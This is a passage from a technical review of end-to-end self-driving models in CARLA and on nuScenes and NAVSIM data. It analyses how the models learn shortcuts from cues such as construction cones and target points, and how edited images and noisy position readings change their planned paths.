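| SimLingo | 82.6 → 71.7 | 79.3 → 55.0 | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) |
| TransFuser++ | 83.3 → 75.4 | 78.5 → 61.1 | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) |
| PlanT 2.0 | 87.8 → 73.3 | 85.0 → 58.0 | 82.9 (−13.7%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) |

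Across all seven models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8%. Irrelevant objects contributed little to this. For the four models in the table, these objects lowered the combined score by an average of 4.4%, compared with 7.2% for unfamiliar reasons to brake, 33.6% for unfamiliar obstacles and 53.6% for rare behaviour.

The scores understate how much the irrelevant objects affected driving, because a needless swerve lowers the score only if the car hits something or breaks a rule. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 both drove about 10% slower when such objects were present. When roadworks stood to the right of the car's lane, SimLingo slowed down and prepared to move left, but usually stayed in its lane. PlanT 2.0 swerved as if the roadworks were directly ahead. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that it could have passed without leaving its lane.

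TransFuser++ had the best score with irrelevant objects, but it also tended to ignore objects that mattered. When unfamiliar objects blocked its lane, its combined score was only 22.8, even though the objects were visible to its cameras and LiDAR. The other three models scored between 11 and 12. On routes where a wall blocked the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it, all four models' scores fell from about 100 to zero.

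A model that hits an obstacle can get a higher driving score than one that stops. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, placed two parked cars closer and closer together until the gap was too narrow to drive through. When the gap was too narrow, SimLingo hit the cars in all 12 runs and had an average driving score of 52.2, while TransFuser++ stopped in all 12 and averaged 40.6. A model that pushes through completes more of the route, which can outweigh the collision penalty. The paper proposes a measure that counts passing without a collision as correct if the gap is wide enough and stopping as correct if it isn't.

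*ROSE-Drive* (2026) adds a separate runtime system to existing models and reports a Fail2Drive driving score of 87.3 for SimLingo with this system, averaged over both kinds of route, compared with about 77 in the original tests. The system's final stage extends it to Fail2Drive's conditions, so the higher score does not show that SimLingo itself handles unfamiliar scenes better.

### Construction cones and other cues in PlanT 2.0

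PlanT 2.0 takes as input a list of each object's type, position, size and heading, together with the route, the speed limit and a coarse map of the road. Experimenters can edit this list directly. Because the model doesn't process images, its needless swerves can't be the result of poor vision.

In the 2025 paper, Gerstenecker and colleagues took a scene with roadworks in the car's lane and moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, then to the right of the car's lane. Both times, the model planned to drive around the roadworks as if they were still in its lane. When the researchers put the roadworks back but removed the cones, leaving only the large warning sign, the model planned to drive straight into the sign.

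This strategy worked on the training data because CARLA's roadworks all have nearly the same layout, and a fixed reaction to cones gave the right path every time. Gerstenecker and colleagues confirmed the result in Fail2Drive's closed-loop tests, where removing the cones reduced PlanT 2.0's combined score from 100 to zero.

Models that use cameras may learn other cues from the same roadworks. TransFuser++ depended on the warning sign that PlanT 2.0 ignored, and without the sign its score fell from 33.2 to zero. Such changes affected SimLingo less, and its score fell from 75.7 to 56.1. Models trained in CARLA may therefore commonly learn a fixed reaction to roadworks, but the object that triggers it varies.

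PlanT 2.0 also relied on the car's own heading. The rule-based driver it learned from only pulls out to overtake when the road is clear, so in the training data a car that has started to pull out is always free to continue. When Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car by 10 to 15 degrees behind an obstacle, the model planned to speed up despite oncoming traffic.

PlanT 2.0 doesn't receive the car's speed as an input, and it seems to have used the speed limit as a substitute. As the limit rose from 50 to 120 km/h, the model planned to stop closer to a crossing pedestrian, as a faster car would. Gerstenecker and colleagues had tried adding the car's speed as an input, but the model drove worse overall, which they attribute to causal confusion.

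### Removing pedestrians from real images

Image editing allows similar tests on real recordings. The experimenter changes one thing in the picture, keeps the speed, command and past positions the same, and runs the model on both versions. Any difference between the two predicted paths must come from the edit or, in a model that samples its output, from chance.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, made two edited versions of each frame. In one, they removed a pedestrian near the car's path and filled the gap with plausible background. In the other, they kept the pedestrian but darkened the image, tinted it blue and added noise to imitate night. They tested six models open-loop, including SimLingo and Alpamayo-1.5.

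The main test used 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore. The car was stationary in most of them, so a plan that ignored the pedestrian was usually still correct. Yang and colleagues therefore ran each scene at the recorded speed and again with speed inputs of 4 and 8 m/s, which gave 4,428 combinations of scene, model and speed. They selected the 787 combinations in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within 1 m of where the pedestrian would be.

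A response counted as genuine avoidance if seeing the pedestrian moved the plan by at least 0.5 m on average and increased the distance to the pedestrian by at least 0.5 m. Only 15 of the 787 responses (1.9%) qualified.

The threshold for movement was not demanding. Braking at a constant rate *a* for *T* seconds shifts the planned positions by an average of

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2\,dt = \frac{a\,T^2}{6}$$

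Over the 2.5 seconds in this test, very gentle braking of 0.5 m/s² already gives 0.52 m.

The added speeds are a bigger concern. The experimenters set the speed input in 734 of the 787 cases. Where the car had been stationary, that speed conflicted with any video or motion history the model received. At the recorded speeds, 1 of 53 responses was genuine avoidance, which is the same rate, but 53 cases are too few to confirm it. Each test also covered only one plan, so the tests can't show whether a model would have braked later.

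### Why a steady plan is not enough

Yang and colleagues measured steadiness on nuScenes frames in which the pedestrian required no reaction. If *D* is the average distance in metres between the plans with and without that pedestrian, the specificity score is

$$\text{SP} = e^{-D/0.5}$$

A model that never responds to pedestrians gets a perfect 1 on the first score. A second score, hazard sensitivity, therefore covers frames where a reaction was needed. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much safer the plan becomes when the pedestrian is visible. The human drivers' paths scored 0.57.

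In the table, the lighting ratio is the average plan shift from removing the pedestrian divided by the shift from the night edit. It should be well above 1.

| Model | Specificity | Hazard sensitivity | Lighting ratio | Speed change in night edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.23 | +37% |
| Latent TransFuser | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.23 | +12% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.47 | −8% |
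| SimLingo | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.23 | +16% |
| AutoVLA | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.44 | −0.3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.25 | −2% |

Alpamayo-1.5 had the steadiest plans, which shifted by about 9 cm when an irrelevant pedestrian disappeared (a specificity of 0.84). But its plans barely changed for relevant pedestrians either. With the speed input set to 8 m/s, it collided with the pedestrian in 11.2% of cases whether or not the pedestrian was visible. Its steadiness is therefore weak evidence that it can tell relevant objects from irrelevant ones.

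A low collision rate can mislead in the same way. DiffusionDrive collided in only 7.6% of cases at 8 m/s, but its plans covered half the distance the human drivers did. The rate rose only to 9.2% when the pedestrian was removed from the image.

SimLingo was the least steady. Its low specificity is partly due to its training, which was done entirely in the CARLA simulator and included no real photographs.

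The night edit changed every model's plan more than removing the pedestrian did. The size of the difference depends partly on how strong the experimenters made the edit, which altered every pixel, so the direction of the change is more informative. DiffusionDrive, SimLingo and Latent TransFuser all planned to drive faster in the dark and pass closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDriveV2, the only one of the six models that also uses LiDAR, planned to slow down and keep more distance.

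### When the edit itself moves the plan

Yang and colleagues checked whether their edits failed to remove objects or added something new. A separate object detector still found the pedestrian in 8.5% of the images edited to remove one. Pasting filled-in patches onto empty road changed the plans 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did. These errors are too small to explain why the night edit had a larger effect than the removal.

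The same problems are harder to rule out in *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026), which tested Alpamayo 1, a predecessor of Alpamayo-1.5, by removing 3,062 objects one at a time from 210 nuScenes images. The paper filled each gap with realistic scenery because a black box or a blur would itself be unfamiliar to the model. Among the common vehicles, removing buses and trucks had the largest effects, but removing a large object also leaves a large area for the image generator to fill.

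Some of the results look like noise. Removing a fire hydrant shifted the plan by 0.54 m on average, more than removing a person (0.46 m), and in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. When Panda and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random seeds, only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank within their scene. They also blanked every camera except the front one and supplied a single still frame, so even the unedited input was unlike the model's training data.

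One safeguard is to measure how much the plan changes when nothing relevant has changed. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, did this for PlanT 2.0 by shuffling the order of its object list, which leaves the scene the same. Shuffling changed the planned speed by more than 2.0 m/s in 1% of cases and shifted the path by more than 1.5 m in 1%. They counted an object as relevant only if removing it changed the plan by more than these amounts.

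They then used this test to check a common shortcut for finding relevant objects, which is to read the model's attention weights (numbers that set how much each object contributes to the network's internal calculations). These weights are a poor substitute for changing the input. On straight roads with one lane in each direction, when the weights singled out one object, removing it changed the plan significantly in at most 27.9% of cases.

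Automated editing makes larger tests possible but adds errors. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model proposed edits to 1,000 front-camera images from Waymo's driving dataset, and an image generator produced 615 of those edits. The planner, SMTS, also receives four seconds of past motion and a route instruction, which stayed the same. In one example, turning a green light red changed the plan from driving on to a full stop.

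In another example, the generator was supposed to add a stop sign but also warped the scene and deleted parked cars. If the plan changes after such an edit, the stop sign may not be the reason. In a third, the generator put a new pedestrian on the pavement, well away from the car's path. The edit was meant to require a reaction but only changed the background.

Gagvani and colleagues also measured how much the image affects the network's internal features compared with the other inputs. They ran 9,000 images through the network with each of three route instructions and two motion histories, one stationary and one at about 6 m/s. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features just before the planner generates paths, and its interactions with the other two inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining 67% came from the route instruction and past motion. These shares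 depend on the histories chosen, since two closer speeds would have produced less variation, and they don't measure effects on the final path.

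## Target points as a steering cue in CARLA

A navigation command such as "left" is the same for every left turn, but many models in CARLA receive a target point instead, and its coordinates change as the car moves. The points along a route are about 30 m apart on average, and each lies at the centre of the lane the car should be in. If the next one is 20 m ahead and 1.5 m to the left, either the lane bends left or the car has drifted to the right. In both cases, the model gets information from the point that it would otherwise have to get from its sensors. A command doesn't provide this information, because it is the same whether the car is in the middle of its lane or halfway out of it.

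A driver that simply follows target points can score close to some camera-based models. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested a baseline that has no sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and always steers towards the target point. On ten Bench2Drive routes, its driving score was 48.57, within five points of UniAD (53.42) and VAD (52.37), which both use six cameras. The baseline finished two of the ten routes without an infraction, while UniAD and VAD finished three each.

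### Steering back to the route

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues credit the discovery of the target-point shortcut to Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), who compared target points with commands as inputs to TransFuser. The model completed an average of 84% of the route with target points and 56% with commands. Route deviations, in which the car strays so far from the planned route that the simulator ends the drive, fell from 0.86 per kilometre with commands to zero with target points.

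Jaeger and colleagues also forced the car off its lane and looked at the waypoints the model predicted from there. The waypoints bent towards the nearest target point, so the model was using the point to correct its steering as well as to choose its route. The earlier results alone didn't show this, because they could mean only that a target point gives clearer directions.

A model trained by imitation needs some way to recover from small steering errors, because after one its cameras show a view that is rare or absent in the expert's driving. The direction to the target point is still useful there, since driving towards the point brings the car back. Relying on the point is a shortcut because it predicts the expert's path in the training data, but the shape of the road and the traffic on it determine which path is right.

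### Near and distant points

The shortcut works better when the target point is closer. Suppose the car is on a straight road, 1 m to the right of the lane centre. If the target point is 10 m ahead, steering straight at it means turning by 5.7°, and the car is back in the centre after 10 m. If the point is 100 m ahead, the turn is only 0.6°, and after 10 m the car has moved 10 cm back towards the centre.

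On a bend, a distant point makes the steering worse. A straight line of length *L* between two points on a bend of radius *R* strays from the lane centre by up to

$$s = R - \sqrt{R^2 - L^2/4} \approx \frac{L^2}{8R}$$

On a bend with a radius of 100 m, the straight line from the car to the target point runs inside the curve by up to 13 cm when the point is 10 m away, 1.1 m at 30 m, and 3.2 m, nearly a full lane width, at 50 m. A model that also uses its cameras will not follow this line exactly, but any pull towards it moves the car to the inside of the bend, which is why these models cut corners.

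Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *SimLingo* that the maximum spacing between target points later rose from 50 to 200 m with Leaderboard 2.0, a harder set of CARLA routes and traffic scenarios. Researchers usually cut the long official routes into short training routes with a single scenario each, and many of these end within 200 m. The next target point is then the end of the route, which is closer than it would be in a full-length test. To reduce this mismatch, Renz and colleagues added longer training routes with three scenarios each.

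*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes scenes in which TransFuser++ correctly pulls into the oncoming lane to pass roadworks. Once the traffic cones disappear from the camera image, the model plans to stay in that lane, and it often hits oncoming traffic. This may happen because the next target point is far away. If the point is 100 m ahead, being one lane (3.5 m) to the side changes its direction by only 2°, which is a weak cue to move back.

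### Average pooling and shifted training views

Jaeger and colleagues traced the shortcut partly to TransFuser's design. Its image and LiDAR branches each produce a feature map, in which every cell *(i, j)* holds a list of numbers *f* describing one part of the scene. TransFuser then averages each map into a single list:

$$\bar{f} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} f_{ij}$$

If the features of a lane marking move from one cell to another, the average over the cells stays the same. The network can partly compensate by encoding a feature's location in its values, but it easily loses fine detail, such as whether the car is half a metre off centre. The target point, by contrast, reaches the last part of the network as two exact coordinates.

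A transformer decoder avoids the averaging. It keeps the cells separate and gives each point on the planned path its own query *q*, a learned list of numbers that determines which cells matter for that point. The network computes a key *k* and a value *v* from each cell, and the decoder combines the values in proportion to how well the keys match the query:

$$o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

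Here *d* is the length of the query. If each cell also includes its position, a query can pick out the lane edge 5 m ahead and retrieve its location.

The other remedy was to add training examples of an off-course car. The simulator records extra camera and LiDAR views, slightly shifted and rotated as if the car had drifted, and the expert's original path remains the correct answer. The model can then learn to use its view of the road to return to the lane centre.

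TransFuser++ includes both changes, along with a new method for setting its speed. It scored 14 points higher than the best earlier model on Longest6, a benchmark of long CARLA routes. Some of that gain may come from the new speed method, which is unrelated to the target point.

### How the target point enters TransFuser++

Better scene features did not remove the shortcut. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports two common failures in TransFuser++. If the target point was far away or in an unusual place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the model failed to predict a usable path. If the point was in the next lane or inside a static obstacle, the car steered sharply towards the point and ignored the traffic and obstacles around it.

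A point can end up inside an obstacle because it marks the centre of the lane whether or not the lane is clear. The rule-based expert that TransFuser++ imitates has a detailed route and shifts it sideways to get around roadworks or a parked car, but the model is given only the point, not the route. These failures also occurred in clear weather on open roads with little traffic, so poor visibility does not explain them.

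Nguyen and colleagues blame the way the model receives the point. TransFuser++ has a six-layer transformer decoder that works with 256 numbers per query. After it comes a much smaller recurrent network, a GRU with 64 numbers of memory, which turns the decoder's output into a path. The target point enters only here, as the GRU's starting memory. Nguyen (2025), in *Addressing the Fundamental Barriers towards End-to-End Driving in Simulation*, a master's thesis that describes the same work in more detail, gives the GRU's equations. In simplified form, for a target point *p*, they are

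$$h_0 = A\,p + a, \qquad h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot n_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1}, \qquad \delta_t = B\,h_t + b$$

The memory *h* starts as a linear function of the target point. At each step, the gate *z*, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory to keep. The rest is replaced with *n*, which is based mainly on the decoder's view of the scene. Each step δ along the path is a linear function of the memory. If the gate is close to 1, most of the old memory is kept, so the first step is roughly *BAp* plus a constant and depends almost entirely on the target point rather than the scene.

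Nguyen describes the link between target point and path as almost linear. This would explain why a distant point could break the path, since very large input coordinates would produce very large steps in the path. TransFuser++ also predicts speed separately, without using the target point. Speed and steering still match on the expert's route, but when the car is off the route, the target point makes the model steer sharply to one side without adjusting its speed to match.

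### Removing the GRU and adding target points

Nguyen and colleagues first improved the training data by rewriting the expert to react only to things the model's sensors could detect. This change alone raised the driving score of TransFuser++ from 83.56 to 84.94 on Bench2Drive and from 22.51 to 34.05 on Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about 2 km. The bias towards the target point remained, so they then made two changes to how the model receives its route.

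For the first, they removed the GRU, scaled the target point's coordinates to between −1 and 1, and fed the point into the decoder alongside the scene features. For the second, they gave the model the target point it had just passed, the current one and the next. The table combines the scores with infraction counts from Nguyen's thesis.

| | One point, with GRU | One point, no GRU | Three points, no GRU |
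|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive driving score | 84.94 | 87.26 | 89.29 |
| Bench2Drive route deviations | 5 | 37 | 22 |
| Longest6 v2 driving score | 34.05 | 40.70 | 42.13 |
| Longest6 v2 route completed (%) | 62.7 | 76.8 | 62.9 |
| Longest6 v2 vehicle collisions | 95 | 120 | 77 |
| Longest6 v2 route deviations | 14 | 34 | 60 |

Removing the GRU raised both scores, mainly because distant or oddly placed points no longer broke the path. The model also became less sensitive to the exact position of the point. According to the thesis, the car's speed was also separated from the navigation command in the decoder's input at this step, so the gain may not come from the target point alone.

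Gerstenecker and colleagues had already found that PlanT 2.0 drove better on average without a GRU. Across three output formats, a linear layer had an average score of 19.3 on CARLA's long validation routes, while two kinds of GRU averaged 16.4 and 15.2. But scores varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 10.5 points. PlanT 2.0 also receives its route as 20 points spaced 1 m apart, so a single distant target could not cause the same errors.

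Zimmerlin and colleagues had earlier given TransFuser++ two target points instead of one, and its driving score on 400 short routes was 82, compared with 85 for one. Nguyen also saw no benefit from three points at first, and traced this to the training data. The software replaced each target point with the next as soon as the car came within 7.5 m, so the current point nearly always gave enough direction by itself and the model had little reason to learn from the others. Nguyen cut this distance to 3 m, so the current point was sometimes so close that it gave almost no information about the path beyond it, and the model had to use the next one.

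With that change, using three target points raised the Bench2Drive score by 2 points. The Longest6 v2 score rose by 1.4 points, which could be chance, since the standard deviation between training runs of the model with one target point was 2.9.

### Fewer collisions but more wrong turns

The model deviated from its route more often when the target point had less influence. Without the GRU, route deviations on Longest6 v2 rose from 14 to 34, and only a small part of the increase came from the car driving about 23% further. With three points, there were 60 deviations even though the car covered 18% less distance, so the rate per kilometre more than doubled again. Vehicle collisions fell by 36%, more than the shorter distance would explain.

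Nguyen and colleagues explain that the model no longer snaps back to the target points after leaving the route, and often fails to return even when the points clearly show the way. The shifted training views teach it to correct small errors, but not to recover from a wrong turn. The thesis suggests further training in which the model drives and learns from its own mistakes.

Some deviations are not driving errors. Nguyen gives the example of a motorway exit where the target points require an abrupt lane change shortly before the road divides. Changing lanes too early counts as leaving the lane, and changing late risks a crash. Missing the exit ends the drive, whereas a human driver who missed it would take the next one.

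The final model, TransFuser v6, scored 95.2 on Bench2Drive and 62 on Longest6 v2, compared with 97 and 73 for the rule-based expert. The best previously published scores were 86.8 and 23. The two changes to the target point account for about 4 points of the improvement on Bench2Drive and 8 on Longest6 v2. Much of the rest came from data. For instance, the Bench2Drive score rose from 90.0 to 94.0 when the hours of driving data increased by half, although the image network also changed at that step.

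Nguyen had to hide the next target point from the model whenever the point was more than 50 m away, because its large coordinates made the steering unstable.

Both benchmarks use towns that the model was trained in. It probably needs target points less there than in new towns, so these results may overstate how well it would drive without target points elsewhere.

### Different target points in training and evaluation

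A model that has learned to use target points at one distance may drive badly when they appear at another. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found such a mismatch in Bench2Drive when they compared the target points in its training data with those that UniAD and VAD received during evaluation.

In the training data, the target point moves smoothly and stays just ahead of the car. Its median distance is 4.94 m, and 90% of frames fall between 4.06 and 6.60 m. The evaluation software thins out the route before choosing a target point, so the point is much further away and jumps forward by tens of metres at a time. The median distance in evaluation was 64.6 m for UniAD and 16.6 m for VAD, and the point was behind the car in 13.7% of UniAD's frames.

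To fix this, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues wrote a new route planner. It only moves forward along the full route and supplies the first point more than 4.06 m from the car. They took the 4.06 m threshold from the training data and did not adjust it to improve the scores. The median distance fell to 6.28 m for UniAD and 6.09 m for VAD.

For VAD, the target points still don't fully match the training data. In about one frame in eight, the target is behind the car, usually around 50 m away, because VAD has left the route, which now runs behind it. No rule for choosing points can reproduce the training data in those frames, since the expert never left the route.

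### Separating the mismatch from the steering override

The steering override in Bench2Drive's default controller complicates the comparison because it also uses the target point. The controller calculates one steering angle from the model's waypoints, aiming about 4 m ahead, and another straight towards the target point. It uses the second if that angle is smaller or if the tracking error is large. The rule was meant to steady the car on straight roads, but in some scenarios it replaced the model's steering in more than half of all frames. It can also cancel an evasive manoeuvre, because swerving around an obstacle takes a large angle, while steering towards a target on the far side of the obstacle takes a small one.

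Aghajanzadeh and colleagues first switched off this override, then also corrected the target points. The table shows the driving scores on the same ten routes, with the share of routes completed without an infraction in brackets.

| Evaluation setup | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Override on, original target points | 53.42 (30%) | 52.37 (30%) |
| Override off, original target points | 19.76 (0%) | 52.49 (30%) |
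| Override off, matched target points | 26.06 (10%) | 59.32 (30%) |

Only UniAD depended on the override. Matching the target points then added 6.3 points for UniAD and 6.8 for VAD. With the override off, the controller no longer steers by the target point, so these gains must come from how the models themselves respond to the route information.

The similar gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because the paper reports no repeated runs and, on ten routes, one route that goes from 30 points to 95 raises the average by 6.5. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also didn't test the matched points with the override on. That could have a different effect, because moving the target would then change the controller's steering as well as the model's input.

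With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.58 and VAD 46.18 across all 220 routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues list published scores of 45.81 for UniAD and 42.35 for VAD under the default setup, so the order of the two models reverses with the corrections. However, the scores come from separate evaluations, and there are no full-benchmark results with only one correction.

The override does not affect the other six models in the study because they don't use the default controller. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did not check whether these models' target points also differed between training and evaluation.

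The gains do not show that UniAD and VAD follow target points as TransFuser does. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues list both among the models that take a navigation command, and because the command is tied to the target point, matching the points also changes when each command arrives. In one of the paper's examples, the original planner issues the right-turn command too early, so the car begins to rotate. At the junction the command switches to straight on, although the car's heading and the road ahead both suit a right turn. This combination does not appear in the training data, so correcting the timing could raise the score even of a model that never receives the point's coordinates.

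## Errors in the car's measured position

The target-point experiments in CARLA took the car's own position as correct. But the coordinates that a model receives depend on that position as much as on the route. If *g* is the target point on the map, *x* the car's measured position and θ its measured heading, the software computes

$$p = R(-\theta)\,(g - x)$$

where *R* is a rotation that turns map directions into the car's forward and sideways directions. The model receives only *p*, so an error in *x* looks exactly like a target point in a different place.

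Position also affects planners that receive no target point. UniAD, for example, combines features from earlier frames with the current ones. It first shifts and rotates the earlier features to account for the car's movement, using the measured positions and headings. MemoryDrivoR uses position to retrieve stored views. Some models in CARLA also pass their waypoints through hand-written rules that compare them with the next target point.

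### How far an error moves the target point

Suppose the car is in the centre of a straight lane and the true target point is directly ahead. The table shows how far sideways the point appears to move when the measurements are wrong.

| Error | Target 10 m ahead | Target 30 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Position wrong by 2 m sideways | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Heading wrong by 5° | 0.9 m | 2.6 m |
| Both, pushing the same way | 2.9 m | 4.6 m |
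| Both, pushing opposite ways | 1.1 m | 0.6 m |

A position error moves every point by the same distance, while a heading error moves points more the farther they are from the car. The two errors move a point equally far at about 23 m. A 2 m shift moves a point from the centre of a 3.5 m lane past the lane edge, which is 1.75 m away. The largest shift in the table moves it by more than a full lane width.

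The direction of the target point matters too, since a model may steer towards it. A position error changes that direction more when the point is closer. The 2 m error changes it by 11.3° when the point is 10 m away, but by only 3.8° at 30 m. The heading error changes it by 5° at any distance.

Errors much smaller than these can be dangerous if the car follows them. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) estimate from typical road and vehicle widths that a car leaves the road after straying just over 0.9 m and enters the opposite lane after 2.4 m. They studied conventional localisation systems, which combine GPS with LiDAR and motion sensors. The most accurate had an average error of about 5 cm, but two others that they tuned themselves were accurate only to within 1 or 2 m.

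### Random noise, slow drift and a constant offset

The effect of a position error also depends on how the error changes over time. With random noise, each reading has an error unrelated to the last. With drift, the error builds up gradually. With a constant offset, every reading is off by the same distance in the same direction.

Random noise has a limited effect on where the route is placed, because successive errors partly cancel. If each reading has a typical error of 1 m, the average of ten readings has a typical error of 0.32 m. A car also can't swerve fast enough to follow every jump.

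The same noise is worse for aligning past frames, because alignment depends on the difference between two position readings. If both readings have independent errors of 1 m, their difference has a typical error of 1.4 m. nuScenes frames are half a second apart, so this error is equivalent to a false speed of 2.8 m/s, more than half the typical speed of about 5 m/s inferred from the VAD results.

A constant offset has the opposite effect. It shifts the whole route but leaves past frames aligned, because it cancels when the software subtracts one position from another. If the measured position were 2 m off to one side on a straight road, a car that steered only by target points would settle 2 m from the lane centre, while one that steered only by its cameras would stay in the centre. The car's distance from the centre would therefore show how much the model relied on its measured position.

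Drift behaves like a constant offset once it has built up, but short tests can miss it. A drift of 5 cm per second produces an error of 2.5 cm between nuScenes frames, 20 cm over NAVSIM's four-second horizon, and 2 m after 40 seconds.

### Route offsets in DeepGoal

In an early test, *DeepGoal* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found almost no effect from position errors of up to 5 m. Its model takes a front camera image and a small picture of the planned route, like the one on a navigation app, and marks the region of the camera image where the car should drive. A separate program then combines this region with laser measurements and sets the steering, so the system is only partly end-to-end.

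Ma and colleagues recorded human driving on a university campus and shifted the route picture by random amounts. They measured the overlap between the model's region and the ground the human driver covered as intersection over union.

| Route offset | Overlap (%) | Direction error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 9.1° |
| Up to 1 m | 76.5 | 9.9° |
| 1 to 2.5 m | 76.1 | 10.3° |
| 2.5 to 5 m | 75.9 | 10.5° |

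Despite this flat response, the model seems to have used the route to choose a direction and the camera to find the road. When Ma and colleagues supplied made-up routes at a crossing, the region turned left, turned right or went straight on to match the route. On a straight road, the region followed the road even when the route showed a turn.

Much of this robustness probably comes from giving the model the route as a picture. A left turn in the picture still looks like a left turn after a 5 m shift, whereas a target point gives the model exact coordinates that it can learn to steer by. The scores are also averages over a campus route with much longer straight sections than turns, so they would largely hide a failure just before a turn, where a 5 m error matters most. The test was also open-loop, meaning that the model's outputs did not control the car.

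### Small position noise in M3CAD

Much smaller errors clearly affected a UniAD-based planner in *M3CAD* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). M3CAD is a dataset of 204 driving sequences from CARLA in which several cars share what their sensors detect. The planner uses the measured positions and headings to line up its own grid of features with grids from other vehicles, then merges them.

Zhu and colleagues added random errors to the car's measured position and heading, with standard deviations of 0.1 m along the car's length, 0.08 m sideways and 1° in heading. The average L2 error of the planned path rose from 0.31 to 0.49 m, and the collision rate rose from 0.02% to 0.13%. The 0.18 m increase in planning error is larger than the standard deviation of the position errors in either direction, which helped cause it. Zhu and colleagues describe the planning as highly resilient, and 0.49 m is small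 compared with the width of a lane.

The heading noise may have caused most of the performance loss. The grid extends 51.2 m from the car in each direction, and at that distance a 1° heading error moves a feature sideways by 0.9 m, about eleven times the sideways position noise. Even 10 m away, the shift is 0.17 m. Zhu and colleagues did not test position and heading noise separately, so this explanation is based only on the geometry.

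Small errors in camera calibration lowered the object detection score from 0.785 to 0.643, slightly more than position and heading noise, which lowered it to 0.666. But the calibration errors raised the planning error only to 0.39 m. Worse detection therefore can't fully explain why position and heading noise harmed planning more.

The result may not apply to a car that uses no information from other vehicles. Without noise, a single-car version had an error of 0.43 m, so the noise more than cancelled the benefit of cooperation, perhaps because the shared grids no longer lined up. Zhu and colleagues don't report the single-car version's error with noise, so it is unclear how much of the added error came from misaligned information from other vehicles.

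### Position noise combined with motion blur

The most recent test, from November 2026, used larger position errors but combined them with heading noise and motion blur. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* added all three to nuScenes recordings to test P2-TTA, a method that adjusts a small part of a model's weights while the car drives. The table shows UniAD's results without P2-TTA. The noise levels are standard deviations, and every row except the first also includes motion blur.

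| Position noise | Heading noise | L2 error (m) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 m | 0.5° | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 m | 1° | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| 1 m | 2° | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| 2 m | 5° | 2.30 | 1.75 |
| 4 m | 10° | 4.05 | 2.68 |

Because the test combined blur with position and heading errors, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from wrong positions. Most of the rise from 0.94 to 1.68 m occurred at the mildest level, where the position noise was only 0.2 m. Either UniAD is very sensitive to small position and heading errors, or the blur caused much of the rise at that level. The paper doesn't include a run with blur alone, which would distinguish the two explanations.

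At the highest level, position and heading noise probably contributed a good deal to the error. The 4.05 m error is far above UniAD's error under severe image noise (1.38 m) or severe artificial snow (1.18 m). This comparison is only suggestive, though, because motion blur damages images differently from noise or snow.

Other planners responded very differently to the middle level of 1 m and 2°. DistillDrive's error almost doubled, from 0.58 to 1.14 m, and DiffusionDrive's rose from 0.57 to 1.00 m, while CoIRL-AD's stayed at 0.63 m. The paper describes how the noise enters the other five models but not CoIRL-AD, so CoIRL-AD may not receive the measured position. Its error was also only 0.65 m under severe image noise, which would explain why the blur did not affect it either.

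P2-TTA itself depends on the measured position, because it compares the position the model expected with the position the sensors later measure. It removed 57.5% to 72.1% of UniAD's added L2 error at the three milder levels, but only 3.9% at 2 m and 5°, and none at 4 m and 10°, where the measurements were too poor to help correct the path.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowAD*, ran another mixed test on nuScenes. They multiplied the camera calibration values and the car's position and heading data by random factors between 0.95 and 1.05. SparseDrive's L2 error rose from 0.58 to 0.65 m. This increase can't be attributed to position alone, and the size of the position error is hard to interpret because it depends on which number the factor multiplies. A 5% change is about 12 cm for a movement of 2.5 m but 50 m for a map coordinate of 1,000 m.

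The planners in these nuScenes tests receive at most a navigation command, not target points, and the command stayed correct. The noise could therefore disturb their estimate of the car's motion and the alignment of past frames, but it could not shift the route.

### Rules that use GPS to override the model

In some CARLA agents (driving systems made up of a network and the software around it), GPS can determine the steering even when the network's waypoints point elsewhere. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined nine open-source agents and found that seven use GPS target points. Two of these, TCP and NEAT, steer towards the next target point when the network's waypoints point too far away from it, a rule much like Bench2Drive's steering override.

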